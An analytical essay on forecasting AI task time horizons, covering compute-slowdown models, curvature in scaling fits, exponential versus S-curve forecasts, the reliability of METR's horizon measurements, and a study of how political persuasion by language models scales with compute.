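*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, uses a within-family slope to predict what happens if compute grows more slowly. Its starting point is that time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor A for the quality of methods. If γ is the slope of log horizon against log compute, then

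growth of log horizon = γ × (growth of log compute + growth of log A).

The paper then assumes that research on methods needs compute for experiments and that nothing else limits it. After a short adjustment, log A grows r times as fast as log compute, for some constant r. Provided that training and experiments keep their shares of the total, this gives

growth of log horizon = γ(1 + r) × growth of log compute.

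Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, as long as γ stays constant. Slower compute growth slows progress through both smaller training runs and slower research.

The first argument for a constant γ comes from trends over time. Between 2019 and 2025, log horizon and log compute both rose at steady rates, so if r is constant, γ must be constant too. If r is not constant, falling returns to compute and accelerating research could have offset each other and produced the same trends.

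Whitfill and colleagues therefore also look within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where methods barely change from one size to the next. Each of their 30 data points pairs a model with a benchmark. For most points, they infer the time horizon from the benchmark score. For Llama, they also measure it on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. The regression fits a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark, and one slope for all of them.

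The shared slope explains 90.6% of the variation that the intercepts leave unexplained, but the points level off at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the larger models had too little text for their size. To correct for this, the researchers used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss, and then the least compute that could have reached that loss. With this adjusted compute, R² rises to 0.949. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 if methods stay the same.

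In an appendix, the researchers let the local slope vary in proportion to compute raised to a power ρ. The best fit has a negative ρ, so returns diminish even on the log-log scale. R² rises again, to 0.972.

They then apply both versions to OpenAI's compute. The Information reported that OpenAI projects its compute growth will slow from about 2028. This slowdown delays a one-week time horizon by 2 years with a constant slope and by 7 years with the falling slope.

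### Why a small gain in fit matters so much

R² is very insensitive to curvature, so even an increase from 0.949 to 0.972 can reflect a substantial bend. Suppose compute is evenly spread and the curve bends steadily. If the local slope at each end of the range differs from the slope in the middle by a fraction δ, the bend explains only δ²/15 as much variance as the line does. For example, a slope 20% steeper at the bottom and 20% shallower at the top than in the middle adds less than 0.3% to the explained variance.

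By the same rule, the extra 0.023 could represent a bend with a δ of about 0.6, which would make the slope at the top of the data only a quarter of the slope at the bottom. This is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because the real points are not a single evenly spread series. Fitting the paper's own type of curve to the same idealised data over four tenfold steps gives a similar ratio, about 30%.

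The forecast starts from the high-compute end of the data, where the line and the curve differ most in slope. In the idealised version, with methods held fixed, the next two tenfold increases in compute would multiply the time horizon by about 8 on the line and 2.3 on the curve. Reaching a given horizon therefore takes far more compute on the curve than on the line, and if compute growth is about to slow, most of the extra compute would be added during the slow period.

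If compute growth halves on the logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase takes 34 months instead of 17. Each tenfold increase still needed after the slowdown therefore adds 17 months of delay. A milestone that needs two more tenfold increases comes almost 3 years late, and one that needs five comes 7 years late.

Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence for the bend weak, although it looks strong if the 30 points are treated as independent. The curve removes almost half of the variance that the line left unexplained, and even with ten separate intercepts, the usual F-statistic for the extra term would be about 15, against a threshold of 4.4. But the points are far from independent, because they come from two families and the same models appear on several benchmarks. When ρ is negative, the curved formula also implies a horizon that no amount of compute could exceed, and data from before a plateau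 identify such ceilings poorly.

It seems reasonable to treat both 2 and 7 years as plausible, since the data can't distinguish between them. The paper estimates that halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50% if researchers' labour also drives progress and keeps growing at its usual rate. AI systems that speed up research would weaken the link between compute growth and the horizon's growth further, but the paper excludes that case from the start.

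### Trends over time

Many of the best-known charts of AI progress have a date on the horizontal axis. They are only indirectly about compute. In the notation above,

yearly gain = k × (tenfold increases in compute per year) + yearly rise in b.

Constant returns to compute would produce a straight line over time if compute and methods both advanced steadily. Diminishing returns would also produce one if faster research made up the difference. A bend over time could come from k, b or the chip budget.

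Ho and colleagues looked for such a bend in their capability score, which is the basis of the ECI. They fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier models and estimated the date of the join as part of the fit. The join fell in April 2024, with the score rising by 0.352 a year before it and 0.689 a year afterwards, or roughly 8 and 16 points a year on the ECI scale. The ratio of 1.95 was just short of the twofold increase they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

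In simulations without any acceleration, the same procedure reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The break is therefore weak evidence by itself. METR's time horizons give it some support, since they seemed to start growing faster in the same year. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, but the estimated break came five months before OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

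Later figures are consistent with the faster rate. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

METR's study of Anthropic shows that the trend in capability over time can differ substantially from the trend in compute. Using the company's internal data, METR found that capabilities on Anthropic's own index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. METR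 also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report.

If METR is right, a chart of Anthropic's scores against log compute would have started to bend upwards in late 2025, even if the return to compute within each model family was unchanged. The finding is also evidence against the assumption that compute is the only limit on research into methods.

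### Exponential growth or a sigmoid

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. A constant doubling time appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. METR considered an S-curve but rejected it because, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it had seen no sign of a slowdown, and an S-curve fitted only to data from its early, exponential part can have almost any ceiling.

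Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disagreed. In February 2026 they fitted an S-curve to METR's 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025, and found that the curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, which makes Ge and colleagues' result depend on the last few points. Those points rose in a nearly straight line, which resembles the middle of an S-curve. The S-curve also has one more parameter than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues tested it only on the data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge that the comparison of errors isn't fair.

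Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of several S-curves, each starting as the previous one levels off, can keep growing rapidly until the last one passes its inflection point, and then flattens. On this view, METR's straight line comes from a series of separate breakthroughs and will continue only if new ones keep arriving. When fitted to METR's data, the model puts the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then levels off.

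That date has passed. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The earlier single S-curve forecast has its inflection point in June 2025, when the horizon was about 2 hours. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so this forecast implies a ceiling of about 4 hours. In the two-part model, each S-curve is at or beyond its midpoint by June 2026 and can at most double from there, so the horizon can at most quadruple, from about 6 hours to about 24. The two exponential forecasts start from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in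 August 2025.

| Forecast | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | about 4 hours |
| Two-part S-curve | below 25 hours, probably nearer 12 |
| Doubling every seven months | about 10 hours |
| Doubling every four months | about 33 hours |
| METR's measurement | about 40 hours |

Neither plateau has appeared. METR's long-run line was also too low, by a factor of about 4, because growth had sped up. Models reached a week-long horizon more than a year before the seven-month trend would have, and so well before either version of the Whitfill forecast. This doesn't show that returns to compute are constant within a family, since methods changed a great deal over the period. Ge and colleagues' broader point still holds, because a plateau could follow if breakthroughs stop. They described their forecast as a plausible alternative to METR's, not as a prediction to rely on.

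*METR Time Horizons* gives a compute-based reason to expect slower growth. It estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. While that share is small, developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budget. The slowdown had not begun by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

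### How far to trust the horizon measurements

Long horizons are hard to measure because the test needs tasks that the best models fail. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, so part of the latest rise could reflect the new task set.

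The growth rate is more reliable than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the horizons by the same factor shifts the line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. Such an error also couldn't make the predicted plateaus fit the data, because it would have shifted the measurements that Ge and colleagues used by the same factor. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which might change the slope, but the analysis could not test for this bias.

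A logarithmic axis also treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty, which isn't quite true. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 systems to estimate the shape of the relation between human time and difficulty for AI, rather than assuming it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to a straight line on the logarithmic axis elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

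Frontier models crossed that easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from the scale. The scale can't explain the growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes.

The tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models did worse on work that needs judgment, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The fitted growth rate describes checkable tasks, mostly in software, and may not carry over to other work.

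### Persuasion as a human outcome

Some studies measure how models affect people instead of how they score on tests. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with almost 77,000 people in which 19 language models tried to change participants' minds on political issues. They reported that persuasion rose by about 1.6 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

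The number of participants makes the estimate of each model's effect fairly precise, but the slope is fitted to only 19 models, however many people take part. The estimate of 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute comes from a straight line in log compute, so it can't show by itself whether the gain shrinks at higher compute. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some open models the same conversational training, which removes one source of confounding, and found that differences in training and prompting could change persuasiveness more than scale did. A forecaster who adds 3.2 points for the next hundredfold increase in compute is therefore assuming both that the relation stays straight and that developers' methods stay related to compute in the same way.
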